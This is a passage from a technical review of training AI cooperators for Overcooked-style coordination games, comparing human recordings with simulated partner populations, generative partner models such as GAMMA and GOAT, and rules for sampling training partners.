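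These studies used different amounts of human data and different numbers of simulated partners. Liang and colleagues had several times as many recordings for their clone, but their fictitious co-play population had only a quarter as many members. The ranking of the two sources therefore depends on how much effort goes into each, and also on the kitchen. Human recordings seem most valuable where people have choices, such as a second recipe, that simulated partners rarely explore.

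The advantage of human data also depends on what a designer does with the simulated data. The agent trained with a model of the Maximum Entropy games used no human games and scored 88, slightly more than the clone-trained agent. Adding human games through human-adaptive sampling raised the score by 5 points in Multi-Strategy Counter and 10 in Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues do not report a significance test for either gain. Judging by their standard errors, the 10-point gain is probably real, but the 5-point gain could easily be chance.

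### Later tests and refinements

Chaudhary and colleagues retested GAMMA in 2025 with 40 new people in the same two kitchens. They trained their own agent with the same kind of model, but searched the latent space for partners with whom the agent did badly. Their agent scored 38% more than GAMMA in Multi-Strategy Counter and about the same in Counter Circuit, where both may be close to the maximum. It also beat a clone-trained agent in both kitchens without using any human games. So the clone-trained agent's lead in the harder kitchen disappeared once methods for generating simulated data improved.

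The best agents in this study and in the one by Zhang and colleagues used no human recordings. Neither study included human-adaptive sampling, so it is still unclear whether human games would improve the newest methods.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaces the single distribution with several. Its method, TALENTS, encodes simulated games much as GAMMA does, then clusters the latent space into groups. Each training partner comes from one of these groups, and the cooperator receives the group's label, so it can learn a different response to each group.

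The cooperator has to work out which group a new partner belongs to. It gives all groups equal weight at first and, after each move, multiplies each group's weight by a factor that is larger the better that group's model predicted the move. It then redistributes a small share α of the total weight equally among the groups. Suppose each group's model in the meeting game assigns a probability of 0.9 to that group's own place and 0.05 to each of the other two, and α is 0.1. If a partner goes to B for five rounds and then switches to A for good, group A takes the lead after two rounds at A, compared with six without the redistribution.

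In the human study, 119 participants played four-minute games in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the population. The study can't show how much of the advantage over GAMMA came from having several centres, because GAMMA's cooperator also received no label. When Liang and colleagues had given their cooperator the partner's latent vector, it learned faster at first and then got worse.

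TALENTS has limits. When tested with simulated partners in Forced Coordination, the agent trained directly with the population did better than both model-based agents, possibly because many of the generated partners were too unskilled for the pair to score. TALENTS was also trained without human games, so it can be expected to cope with new people only if they play somewhat like the simulated partners used in training.

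All of these kitchens let both players see everything. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, show that when each player sees only nearby squares, two partners who behave differently may leave almost the same record from one player's viewpoint, so the encoder places them close together and loses their differences. To address this, they first train an encoder on both players' combined views, then train a second encoder to imitate it using only one player's view.

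With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, their agent averaged 126 points in a ring-shaped kitchen, compared with 49 for GAMMA. In the Forced Coordination layout, the difference was within the margin of error. The agent also has extra networks that predict where a hidden partner is and what it will do, so better partner models account for only part of the gain. The lesson for anyone recording people in a real home is to save both people's viewpoints, even if the finished robot will have only one.

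### Diffusion models and models of individuals

A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. This helps with continuous movements. If half the people steer left around a table and half steer right, a simple clone that predicts the average angle drives into the table, while a diffusion model can steer to one side. In Overcooked, where actions are discrete, a clone can already give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, but diffusion by itself doesn't stop it from switching between them at every step.

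*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) gives a diffusion model a short description of what the player is trying to do. A vision-language model first describes the recorded behaviour, and a variational autoencoder learns to produce such descriptions from recent play. It produces a new one at regular intervals. A designer can also write the opening description, for example to request a cook who concentrates on plates.

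In robot tasks, this method, MIMIC, reproduced human movements more faithfully and with more variety than earlier forms of cloning. In Overcooked, it scored higher with a human proxy than other cloned agents did, but that is not evidence that it would make a good training partner. Trivedi and colleagues propose using such models in place of people for testing. *PADiff* (2025) also uses diffusion for cooperation with strangers, but to model the cooperator's own policy rather than its partners.

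Models of individual people are most advanced in chess, which has millions of recorded games. Earlier researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each of 400 players. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) uses one shared model with a small style vector for each person, in both chess and the video game Rocket League. The method can learn a new player's vector from a few games, which suits coordination data because most studies have only a few games per person. A designer could train with partners drawn from around each person's vector instead of around one average.

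Such a model may stop resembling the person when its partner changes. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes tests on new positions, on new players, and on later games by the same person. *Amadeus* (2026) adds a test closer to coordination. It withholds every game that a group's members played with each other, builds a model of each member from their other games, and lets the models play together. It then compares the results with the real games. The same design would work for cooks, as long as each person had played with several partners.

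### Dividing a budget between people and simulation

No study has measured how best to divide a budget between human and simulated games, but the costs and results so far suggest simulating most of the games and using a small number of human ones to steer the simulation. Recent online studies paid participants around $20 an hour. If a pair needs half an hour for the instructions and eight short games, each game costs about $2.50. The 38 human games for Multi-Strategy Counter would then cost about $95, which is very little compared with the cost of a researcher's time. Replacing the 100,000 simulated games with human ones would be too expensive, at $250,000.

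A designer can therefore begin with a varied simulated population and a model of its games, then record perhaps 20 pairs of people, which is enough to estimate the average human encoding. If people's encodings have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the average of 40 people will typically be off by 1/√40, or about 0.16, in each dimension, so more recordings would hardly change it. Finding separate groups and unusual players takes many more people.

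To decide whether to record more games, the designer can leave a quarter of the people out of the fine-tuning and check how well the decoder predicts their actions. If it predicts nearly everyone about equally well, the rest of the money can go to computing time and a final test with new people. If it fails for some of them, the designer should watch their games. If those people use a recipe or route that the simulated population lacks, the designer needs new simulated partners as well as more recordings, because the model can learn from a few human games that a strategy exists without learning to carry it through a whole game.

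## Why partner populations miss rare strategies

A designer can record dozens of people or train dozens of agents and still miss a rare strategy. The sample may be too small to include it, or the training method may fail to find it. Some methods find such a strategy but score it too low to keep. Each cause has different signs and needs a different remedy.

### Too few people or training runs

If a share p of people use a strategy, the probability that at least one person in a random sample of n uses it is

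$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the meeting game, 5% of people go to C. A sample of 20 people has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance requires 59 people. The same calculation applies to training runs. If one run in 100 settles on a strategy, a set of eight runs has only an 8% chance of including it.

| Share of people or runs | In a sample of 8 | In 20 | In 32 | In 128 | Sample needed for 95% |
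|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 81% | over 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 28% | 72% | 299 |

Building partners from recordings of people takes a larger sample than this, because one example of a strategy is seldom enough. A 95% chance of including at least three C people requires a sample of 124. If the designer splits 20 people evenly into training and test groups, the chance that both groups include a C person is only 16%. People may also hide their preferences by giving way to their partners. If C people insist on C only when their partner wants it too, the chance that any of ten random pairs meets at C is 2.5%.

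When partner populations are too small, different populations of the same size miss different strategies. Teiletche and colleagues trained five populations of four self-play agents each on a game where two players have to meet at one of four landmarks. The populations covered 2.8 landmarks on average. One covered all four, while every agent in another went to the western landmark.

Chance alone can explain this result, which they describe as a collapse to a few conventions. Four agents that each picked one of the four landmarks at random would cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or 2.73, landmarks on average. With sixteen runs, random picks would have a 96% chance of covering all four.

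A designer can use the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, to judge roughly what share of people play in ways that a sample misses. The formula divides the number of strategies that only one person used by the number of people in the sample. If a sample of 20 people contains three such strategies, about 15% of the public probably play in ways that the sample doesn't include.

### Runs that stop at the easy part

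Extra training runs are less useful when some strategies are much easier to learn than others. Teiletche and colleagues trained 20 self-play agents in an Overcooked kitchen where a cook has to start each pot after filling it, and the team earns points for every completed step as well as for deliveries. They recorded what each agent did when playing with a copy of itself.

Fetching onions and putting them in pots made up 80% of the steps these pairs completed. This share is high partly because one soup takes three onions, and handling them accounts for six of the ten steps in the recipe. The runs failed at the end of the recipe. Eight of the 20 pairs almost never started a pot, 11 almost never collected any soup, and none of them served it.

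The likely reason is that a cook acting at random often picks up an onion and earns points for it at once, but serves soup only after a long series of correct steps. Strouse and colleagues also gave their agents an extra point for each ingredient put in a pot, but those agents trained for a billion steps and learned to deliver soup. Teiletche and colleagues trained their cooperators for 4 million steps in this kitchen. If the partners trained for about as long, many of them may not have finished learning, so the result is weak evidence about how self-play populations turn out after long training.

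Fictitious co-play also missed rare strategies, because it used copies from the same kind of runs. A copy of an onion fetcher from early in training still fetches onions, but less well. The table gives the average scores of each method's cooperators with four scripted partners.

| What the scripted partner does | POPGEN | Self-play population | Fictitious co-play | Maximum Entropy Population | CoMeDi |
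|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills pots and starts them | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Fills pots but never starts them | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Fetches dishes and serves soup | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for soup, then serves it | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

The self-play and fictitious co-play cooperators could help someone who handled the onions, but scored nothing with someone who waited for them to do so. CoMeDi's cooperators, which mostly loaded pots themselves, did better with the two serving partners. None of the methods prepared its cooperators well for a partner who fills a pot and leaves someone else to start it. (Results in the first row varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 117 for the self-play population.)

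Runs that miss a strategy for this reason resemble each other more than would be expected by chance, and they share the strategies that are easy to find through random play. A designer could check for this by adding a temporary reward for the missing step. If the agents keep taking that step after the reward is removed, the strategy works and ordinary training had failed to reach it. If they stop, the strategy probably earns fewer points, as tomato soup did in Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato kitchen. No study has used this test for diagnosis.

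### Partners who do only part of the work

Some useful partners, such as a cook who only handles onions, score nothing in self-play. A method that keeps only partners with high self-play scores will reject this cook. Yet the scripted partner that fills and starts pots reached 341 points with a suitable cooperator, the highest score in the table.

People do divide the work this way. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues wrote that it seemed most efficient when a partner chose a role and kept to it, for example by filling the pot while the participant plated and delivered the soup.

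CoMeDi's objective rates such a specialist poorly for two reasons. Suppose a pot filler scores 0 with its copy and 100 with an earlier partner that can do every job. The self-play term adds nothing, and the cross-play term subtracts points because the pot filler and the earlier partner work well together. A duplicate of the earlier partner would rate higher.

The same problem affects the regret estimate of Chaudhary and colleagues, who subtract the cooperator's score with a partner from that partner's self-play score. Suppose the pot filler scores 0 in self-play and 0 with the cooperator, but could score 341 with a better cooperator. The true regret is 341, but the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for a partner with whom nobody can score. A search for high regret would therefore not prioritise the pot filler. This follows from the formula, and no study has measured how many specialists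 such a search misses.

Self-play doesn't rule out every division of labour. In Forced Coordination, one policy can learn to pass ingredients when it starts in the left room and to cook when it starts in the right one. But a policy that tries to cook in both rooms gets a low score. Partly trained copies can also add specialists by accident, though they may all have the same speciality, like the onion fetchers.

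The designer can check for this gap by training a best response to each partner and comparing the pair's score with the partner's self-play score. A specialist does much better with the best response than with a copy of itself. If no partner shows such a difference, the population probably has no specialists. Methods that train a partner with a separate teammate, such as hidden-utility self-play, avoid this cause of the gap.

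### How CoMeDi lost the tomatoes

A diversity objective can exclude a strategy. Liang and colleagues used CoMeDi to train eight partners in Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and none of the eight used tomatoes. This is surprising because CoMeDi favours partners that score badly with earlier ones, and an onion cook and a tomato cook who ruin each other's soups should meet that criterion.

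Liang and colleagues explain that mixing the two strategies can leave the game unable to recover, and that CoMeDi's objective therefore doesn't favour having both. They don't describe the steps, but the likely cause is mixed-play, CoMeDi's remedy for sabotage, in which the new partner takes over both roles partway through a game. If onions and tomatoes are already mixed in the pots by then, even a tomato-cooking partner that isn't sabotaging the game will struggle.

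An example with invented scores shows how this could reverse the ranking. Teiletche and colleagues report that the original implementation gives cross-play a weight of 0.25 and mixed-play a weight of 1. Suppose a good pair scores 100 in a full game. Mixed-play counts only the part after the takeover, which is half the game on average, so a good pair that inherits a usable kitchen scores 50.

| Candidate for the next partner | Self-play | With the earlier onion cook | Mixed-play | Objective |
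|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another onion cook | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 − 25 + 50 = 125 |
| Tomato cook | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 − 0 + 10 = 110 |

With these numbers, the duplicate wins. The tomato cook would need more than 25 points in mixed-play to overtake it. Without the mixed-play term, the tomato cook would win by 100 to 75. Retraining the population with a mixed-play weight of 0 would therefore test the explanation. If it is correct, tomato cooks should appear, perhaps along with some saboteurs.

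The meeting game doesn't have this problem, because a missed round doesn't affect later rounds and two B partners can meet as soon as they take over. Mixed-play is most likely to remove a convention when mixing it with another does lasting damage. An honest partner with an incompatible recipe can then score as badly as a saboteur.

The gap showed up in the tests with people, where CoMeDi's cooperators scored lower in Multi-Strategy Counter than any other kind of agent. The generative model that Liang and colleagues trained on games between the eight partners helped very little there. In an earlier round of tests, the score was 32.3 points with the model and 32.0 without it.

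The model learned from 100,000 games, and no cook used a tomato in any of them. Its decoder learns to give high probabilities to the recorded actions, which pushes the probability of picking up a tomato towards zero for every latent vector it trains on. Liang and colleagues call this problem "garbage in, garbage out", and more games from the same eight partners would only have reinforced it.

### Blends of known strategies

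In the same paper, Liang and colleagues write that their model can generate behaviours that go "far beyond the training data". Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE map of latent vectors, on which the model's samples cover a larger area than the simulated population's games. But t-SNE doesn't preserve areas reliably, and the map doesn't show whether people would notice any difference in how the partners play.

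Combining the habits of known partners may be enough to help with many new people, but it is not guaranteed to produce a strategy that was absent from all the training games. Suppose a model of the meeting game trains only with A and B partners. Its latent vectors can represent either kind of partner or a mixture of both, but the decoder is never trained to choose C. It might still choose C when given an extreme vector that was not used in training, but only by accident.

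Results from Chaudhary and colleagues fit this account. In their one-move game, CoMeDi's partners found all the solutions, and the method that used a model of those partners also covered them all. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the partners' coverage was poor, and so the model's was too. Searching a frozen model for difficult partners doesn't remove this limit, because the search can only find partners the model can already produce.

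A designer can find out where a rare strategy was lost by counting events, such as tomatoes picked up, in both the original games and a few thousand games played by generated partners. If no one picks up tomatoes in the original games, the designer needs new data. If players pick them up there but the generated partners don't, the model has failed to learn the behaviour, and changing its settings may help.

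### Averages that hide the loss

Even a designer who tests the cooperator may not notice that a strategy is missing. In the meeting game, if C people are left out of training, each of them loses all 9 points, but the average falls by only 0.45, or less than 5%. If the designer tests both cooperators with 20 people, there is a 36% chance that none of them is a C person, and then the two cooperators score the same.

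Individual results can reveal rare strategies that an average hides. Sarkar and colleagues compared 25 people's games in Coordination Ring with CoMeDi's eight conventions and found that 20 people mainly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third. One player matched the eighth convention in 65% of the situations that the classifier could assign, and the first in only 27%. An agent that handled only the first convention could have scored well on average and still been a poor partner for this player. This problem would appear as very low scores for a few people, with little change in the average.

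### Whether a larger population helps

Strouse and colleagues measured the effect of population size directly, with a human proxy as the test partner.

| Self-play agents | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered per game | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The standard deviations between runs are 0.3 to 0.6, too large to distinguish the three largest populations. The test provides little evidence about rare strategies because the proxy imitated very few human games and so probably lacked most rare habits. The scores may have levelled off because the population already covered the proxy's common habits. Strouse and colleagues expect that more complex games may need an "unrealistically large" population.

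Each agent trained for at least three days on one GPU, so a population of 32 needed at least 96 GPU-days and one of 128 needed at least 384. If one run in 100 finds a strategy, quadrupling the compute in this way raises the chance that the population includes it from 28% to 72%.

The cooperator also practises less with each partner in a larger population. With three saved copies of each agent, 250,000 practice games come to about 2,600 per partner in the smaller population and 650 in the larger one.

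The number of training runs needed to cover every strategy rises quickly when a task has many equally good solutions. The four-goal game of Kang and colleagues has 24. If each run finds one at random, ten runs cover 8.3 of them on average, and it takes about 145 runs to have a 95% chance of covering all 24. Liang and colleagues argue for a generative model for a similar reason, that representing every strategy with a separate agent soon becomes impractical.

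Adding partners to a population mainly helps when a strategy is missing because the sample was small. It helps less when nearly every training run learns the same easy strategy, and hardly at all when the training method rejects the missing strategy. A ninth CoMeDi partner would be trained on the same objective as the second, and a thousand partners with high self-play scores would still include no pot fillers. This is an inference from the training objectives, since none of these studies enlarged a population to look for a particular missing strategy.

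### Which rare behaviours to cover

Some unusual moves are just mistakes and don't need a training partner to represent them. Suppose A people in the meeting game go to C by mistake in 10% of rounds, and nobody else makes mistakes. A stranger who opens at C is then more likely to be an A person making a mistake (0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07) than a C person (0.05). If the stranger goes to C again in the second round, the probability that they are a C person rises to 88%. Similarly, in recordings, a habit that one person repeats over several games and with several partners is worth modelling, but a single odd move usually isn't.

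A behaviour can also be rare as a complete strategy but common in parts of a game. In Coordination Ring, only two of the 25 players mainly followed CoMeDi's third convention, but it was the best match in 25% of the situations that Sarkar and colleagues could assign to a convention. Many players evidently followed it some of the time.

Discarding the five conventions that nobody mainly followed would be hasty. Even if 11% of people mainly followed one of them, a group of 25 would include no such person about one time in 20. The participants were also playing with CoMeDi's own cooperator, which may have influenced what they did.

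It also matters whether some responses to a partner score better than others. A cooperator can learn to work around someone who stands still, but can learn nothing from a partner with whom every response scores zero. Saboteurs that wait for a secret signal have a best response, but Sarkar and colleagues consider such behaviour very unlikely in real partners. Teiletche and colleagues warn that incoherent partners may teach a cooperator habits that do harm with realistic ones. They give this as a reason to filter strategies for quality, but did not measure the harm separately.

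Covering a rare strategy can also cost other people points. Suppose it gains g points for a share p of people and costs everybody else c points. The average rises if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,c$$

In Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato experiments, training with hidden preferences instead of fictitious co-play raised the score by 262.3 points with a scripted tomato cook and lowered it by 3.4 with people who preferred onions. Given these figures, the average score rises if more than 1.3% of people play like the tomato cook. This estimate is rough because it combines results from scripted and human partners, and the small loss may be due to chance, but it suggests that even quite rare strategies can be worth covering.

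In the average, a small loss for many people still counts the same as a complete failure for a few. If C were the only place wheelchair users could reach, a designer would have to cover it even if there were very few of them.

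## Choosing which partners to train with, and how often

Even when a population contains the rare partners, the designer has to decide how often the cooperator trains with each partner. These frequencies are the weights p_i in the training objective. The designer can match the frequencies found among people, draw every partner equally often, or draw difficult partners more often. A fourth option is adversarial search, in which a second learning algorithm looks for partners with whom the cooperator does badly.

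Suppose the cooperator in the meeting game starts at A and then goes wherever its partner last went, so it scores 10 with A people and 9 with everyone else. The rules would then divide its next practice games as follows.

| Rule | A partners | B partners | C partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares found among people | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| More games with difficult partners | 2.8% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
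| Search for the lowest score | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Training with each type of partner as often as it occurs among people makes the training objective match the average score with people, provided that the partners play like them. But a designer who has recorded only 20 people may not have seen anyone of type C, and would then give the agent no practice with that type. The agent would also get little practice with very rare types, since a partner representing one person in a thousand would appear in only 250 of 250,000 games.

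Training with every partner equally often requires no knowledge of people, but the result depends on which partners are in the population. If eight out of ten self-play runs settled on A, A partners get 80% of the games. With one partner for each place instead, all three openings earn 9.33 points in training, so the cooperator may still learn to open at C, which averages only 9.05 with people.

A designer can also average the first two rules. This gives A partners 52% of the games, B partners 29% and C partners 19%. A is still the best opening, and the cooperator gets almost four times as much practice with C as it would if partners were chosen in the same proportions as among people.

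### Average score or worst case

The first round of the meeting game shows what a designer gives up by protecting the people who are worst off.

| Policy | With an A person | With a B person | With a C person | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at A, then follow the partner | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.70 | 9 |
| Open at random, then follow the partner | 9.33 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 9.33 |

No policy has a higher worst case than the random opening. With people who never move, a cooperator can expect at most 9 points plus its probability of opening at the right place. Its probabilities of opening at each of the three places add up to 1, so at least one is a third or less.

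Opening at A is better for most people. Switching to a random opening lowers each A person's expected score by 0.67 points and raises each B or C person's by 0.33, so 70% of people lose and 30% gain. The gain is also only an average, since a C person still misses the first round in two games out of three.

If the designer knows roughly how common each group is and a missed round does little harm, opening at A is better. Its average is 9 plus the share of A people, so it beats the random opening whenever that share is above a third. The designer's estimate of 70% could be far too high without changing the decision. The worst case matters more when the shares are unknown, when the agent will serve a different public from the one in the recordings, or when failing one person is serious.

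A good worst case in training covers only the partners in the training set. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) proves a limit on how much lower the score can be in other scenarios. If every new scenario is within a distance ε of a training scenario, the guaranteed score falls by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T^{2}\rho}{2}$$

where T is the number of steps and ρ the largest reward in one step. In the meeting game this is 50ε points, so a guarantee of 9.33 is worthless once ε reaches 0.19. The loss grows with the square of the game's length, so the guarantee is far weaker in a 400-step kitchen.

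### More practice with difficult partners

Zhao and colleagues worry that a cooperator trained for the highest average will concentrate on easy partners, who bring in the most points, and neglect difficult ones. Their remedy is *prioritised sampling*. They first considered drawing each partner with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its score with the cooperator. For stability, they used ranks instead:

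$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

The partner with the highest score has rank 1 and the one with the lowest score has rank n. With β = 0, all partners are equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, the lowest-scoring partner is chosen for nearly every game. Zhao and colleagues set β to 3. With three partners, the weights are 1, 8 and 27, so the most difficult partner gets 75% of the games. The ranks change as the cooperator learns.

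In the meeting game, this pushes the cooperator towards the random opening. If it seldom opens at C, the C partner has the lowest score and gets the most games, which makes the cooperator more likely to open at C. The pressure stops only when all three openings are equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for a cooperator that always trains with its most difficult partner. Under some technical conditions, training converges to a policy whose lowest score can't be improved by any small change. They add that the policy with the highest average score can't have a higher lowest score than this one. That doesn't follow, because a very different policy might still have a higher lowest score.

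Their experiments support the prioritisation, but only with simulated partners. Removing it lowered the cooperator's scores with a human proxy. In a study with people, the complete method scored higher on average than fictitious co-play and TrajeDi, and about as high as two people playing together. That study did not include a version without prioritisation, so we don't know how much prioritisation contributed to the result.

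The rule also does not distinguish partners who are difficult from partners who are unskilled. Zhao and colleagues train the cooperator with 15 partners, which are copies of five agents, each saved as a beginner, at a middle stage and at its best. If the five beginners had the lowest scores and the five best copies had the highest, the beginners would be the partners in 79% of the games and the best copies in 1.6%. Practice with beginners may well be useful, since unfinished copies also helped fictitious co-play. But the rule would keep choosing them even after the cooperator had learned everything it could from them.

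### Why searching for the lowest score fails

An adversarial search takes prioritisation to its limit. One algorithm chooses the partner that lowers the score most, and the other trains the cooperator to raise it:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu)$$

Suppose the search in the meeting game can also choose a partner who never turns up. This partner scores 0 with every cooperator, so the search settles on it. The cooperator then earns 0 whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

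Chaudhary and colleagues saw something similar in Multi-Strategy Counter, even though their search could only choose partners from a frozen model of cooperative play. The search spent most of training in one region of the latent space, where partners earned little reward and one stood still in a corner.

*Regret* avoids this problem by comparing the cooperator's score with what is possible:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\mu)=V(BR(\mu),\mu)-V(\pi,\mu)$$

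The absent partner has a regret of 0 − 0 = 0, so a search for high regret would not favour it. A cooperator that always goes to A also has a regret of 0 with a partner who picks A or B at random, because no policy could score more. With a partner who picks B, the same cooperator scores 0 when it could score 10, so its regret is 10 and practice with that partner can help.

*ROTATE* (2025) shows that a cooperator whose largest regret is zero plays as well with every partner as a best response to that partner would. This is a high standard. In the meeting game, even the random opening has a regret of 0.67 with everyone, because the cooperator can't predict where a stranger will go first.

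### GOAT, step by step

Chaudhary and colleagues' regret-based search, GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), uses the same kind of generative model as Liang and colleagues' GAMMA.

1. Train the generative model on 100,000 games between partners from a Maximum Entropy Population, then freeze it.
2. Draw a random vector z and pass it to the adversary, a small neural network that turns it into a new vector z′.
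3. Let the model play as the partner μ_z′, once with a copy of itself and once with the cooperator.
4. Subtract the second score from the first to estimate the regret.
5. Update the adversary to produce vectors with higher regret, update the cooperator to score more with the chosen partners, and repeat from step 2.

The estimate in step 4 is

$$\hat R(\pi,z')=V(\mu_{z'},\mu_{z'})-V(\pi,\mu_{z'})$$

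The adversary also receives a penalty for moving away from the standard normal distribution, because the model has had little training on vectors far from the distribution's centre.

Suppose the cooperator in the meeting game always goes to A. Its estimated regret is 0 with A partners and 10 with B and C partners, so the adversary might start by choosing B partners. Once the cooperator learns to go to B after a miss, its regret with B partners falls to 1. If it still fails with C partners, its regret with them stays at 10, and the adversary switches to them. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the latent space, where the adversary's choices clustered in one region for a while and then moved to another.

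A saboteur with a secret handshake produces high regret, so a search for high-regret partners would favour it. If training could change the partners themselves, it might create such saboteurs. Freezing the model prevents this, as long as the original games contain no sabotage.

### Results in the one-move game and with people

The solutions to the one-move game are worth different numbers of points. CoMeDi played the lower-scoring ones about equally often, regardless of their value, while GOAT gave low probabilities to the two worth the least. Chaudhary and colleagues consider GOAT's behaviour an advantage. It helps with earning points, but not necessarily with representing the range of human behaviour, because people may prefer a lower-scoring solution, as some did with tomato soup.

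Chaudhary and colleagues tested the effect of regret by replacing it with a search for the lowest score. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the cooperator trained with regret scored higher with a human proxy than the one trained with the lowest-score search. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with people.

In the study with 40 people, GOAT's 38% lead over GAMMA in Multi-Strategy Counter was significant, as were its leads over the other four methods. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was significantly better than fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and a clone-trained agent, but not than GAMMA (p = 0.349) or Maximum Entropy Population (p = 1.0). GOAT had outscored GAMMA in both kitchens when paired with the human proxy, but the study with people did not confirm the gain in Counter Circuit.

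GOAT and GAMMA learn from the same kind of simulated games. The main difference is that GAMMA draws its vectors at random, so the 38% is good evidence that choosing partners by regret can help. The reported p-values are as hard to trust as those in the GAMMA study, since one is around 10⁻¹⁸⁰ even though each agent played only about 20 games in each kitchen.

### Partners that the estimate undervalues

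Apart from chance variation, GOAT's estimate never exceeds the true regret, because a copy of the partner is one possible response and the best response scores at least as high. But the estimate can be far too low for specialists such as the pot filler, as the invented scores in the table show.

| Partner | With its copy | With its best response | With the cooperator | Estimated regret | True regret |
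|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 60 | 60 | −60 | 0 |
| Fills pots but never serves | 0 | 240 | 100 | −100 | 140 |
| Skilled cook with an unfamiliar route | 200 | 220 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

A search for the lowest score would choose the partner in the corner, and GOAT would choose the skilled cook. The cooperator has most to gain from training with the pot filler, but GOAT ranks that partner last. GOAT's estimate for the pot filler falls further as the cooperator improves. The estimate also undervalues beginners who do badly with each other but well with a competent teammate. GOAT therefore tends to neglect unskilled partners, while Zhao and colleagues' rule tends to favour them.

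Measuring regret against a best response would rank the pot filler first. *ROTATE* points out that the designer can use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response instead of finding an exact one. The approximation still underestimates the regret, but if it scores higher with the partner than a copy of the partner does, the underestimate is smaller.

A best response takes more computation than a copy because it needs its own training, whereas a copy requires one extra game per partner. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, report one to two hours on a graphics processor for each best response in Overcooked. At that rate, checking 1,000 partners would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while one GOAT cooperator needs about a day in total. Checking a new partner for each of 250,000 practice games would be infeasible.

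One approach that uses less compute is to save every policy the project has trained, let each candidate partner play with a few of them, and use the highest score in place of the self-play score. If one of the saved policies serves soup, this method detects the pot filler's regret. Another is to train a single response network that receives the partner's latent vector and learns alongside the cooperator. The GOAT experiments tested neither idea.

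### Whether one policy can use all the variety

A cooperator trained with a wide range of partners may still learn a compromise that works moderately well with all of them. Ni and colleagues argue that this is easier to learn than recognising partners and responding to each, so training may stop there. They expect the problem to grow with the population of partners.

They illustrate it with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob then either guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or passes for 0 points. He then sees the correct number. Different Alices use different codes.

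If all 24 possible codes are equally common, any fixed way of reading the signals is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per round on average. The best policy that ignores earlier rounds is to pass every time, which scores 0. If Bob instead passes on the first three new signals and remembers what each one meant, he can work out the fourth by elimination and scores about 13 out of 16.

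A single policy with a memory could play this way, but when Ni and colleagues trained one Bob policy with many Alices, it learned a compromise. It did about as well as their own method with a small pool of Alices but fell behind as the pool grew.

Their method trains several specialists and chooses between them during the game. It first groups the training partners by how well they play together. Each training run produces a pair of policies, one for each role. For pairs A and B, the similarity is

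$$s(A,B)=\frac{V(A_1,B_2)+V(B_1,A_2)}{V(A_1,A_2)+V(B_1,B_2)}$$

In the meeting game, two pairs that both meet at A have a similarity of 20/20 = 1, while a pair that meets at A has a similarity of 0 with a pair that meets at B. Because the measure uses the teammate from the same run instead of a copy, it can also detect when a pot filler works well with a server.

An algorithm then divides the pairs into groups, and a separate best response trains with each group. Other networks learn to predict a partner's next task, such as putting an onion in a pot. One general network learns from all the groups, and each of the others learns from a single group. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network has made predictions closest to those of the general network, and uses the best response trained with that group. *Theory of mind* in the paper's title refers to this inference about what a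 partner intends to do.

Ni and colleagues compared the method with a single best response in seven Overcooked kitchens, using ten training partners and ten new ones. It did as well or better in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In Counter Circuit, they also varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. The single best response improved with more partners, but the specialists improved more.

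The comparison may favour the specialists, because every best response apparently trained for the same 40 million steps. Three specialists would then have three times as much training in total as the single policy. The new partners also came from the same training procedure as the old ones, and no people took part, so it is unclear how well the method would recognise a person who fits none of the groups.

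### Telling the cooperator what kind of partner it has

A designer can also keep one policy and give it information about its partner. In *PECAN*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a network that uses earlier games to classify a partner's skill as low, medium or high, and they give this label to the cooperator as an input. To create more partners, they average the action probabilities of several policies at the same skill level, with new random weights each time. They also use Zhao and colleagues' ranking, but apply it to groups of partners instead of individuals.

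These mixtures, like partners built from pooled recordings, may switch between conventions in a way no real person does, but they may still help prepare a cooperator for inconsistent people.

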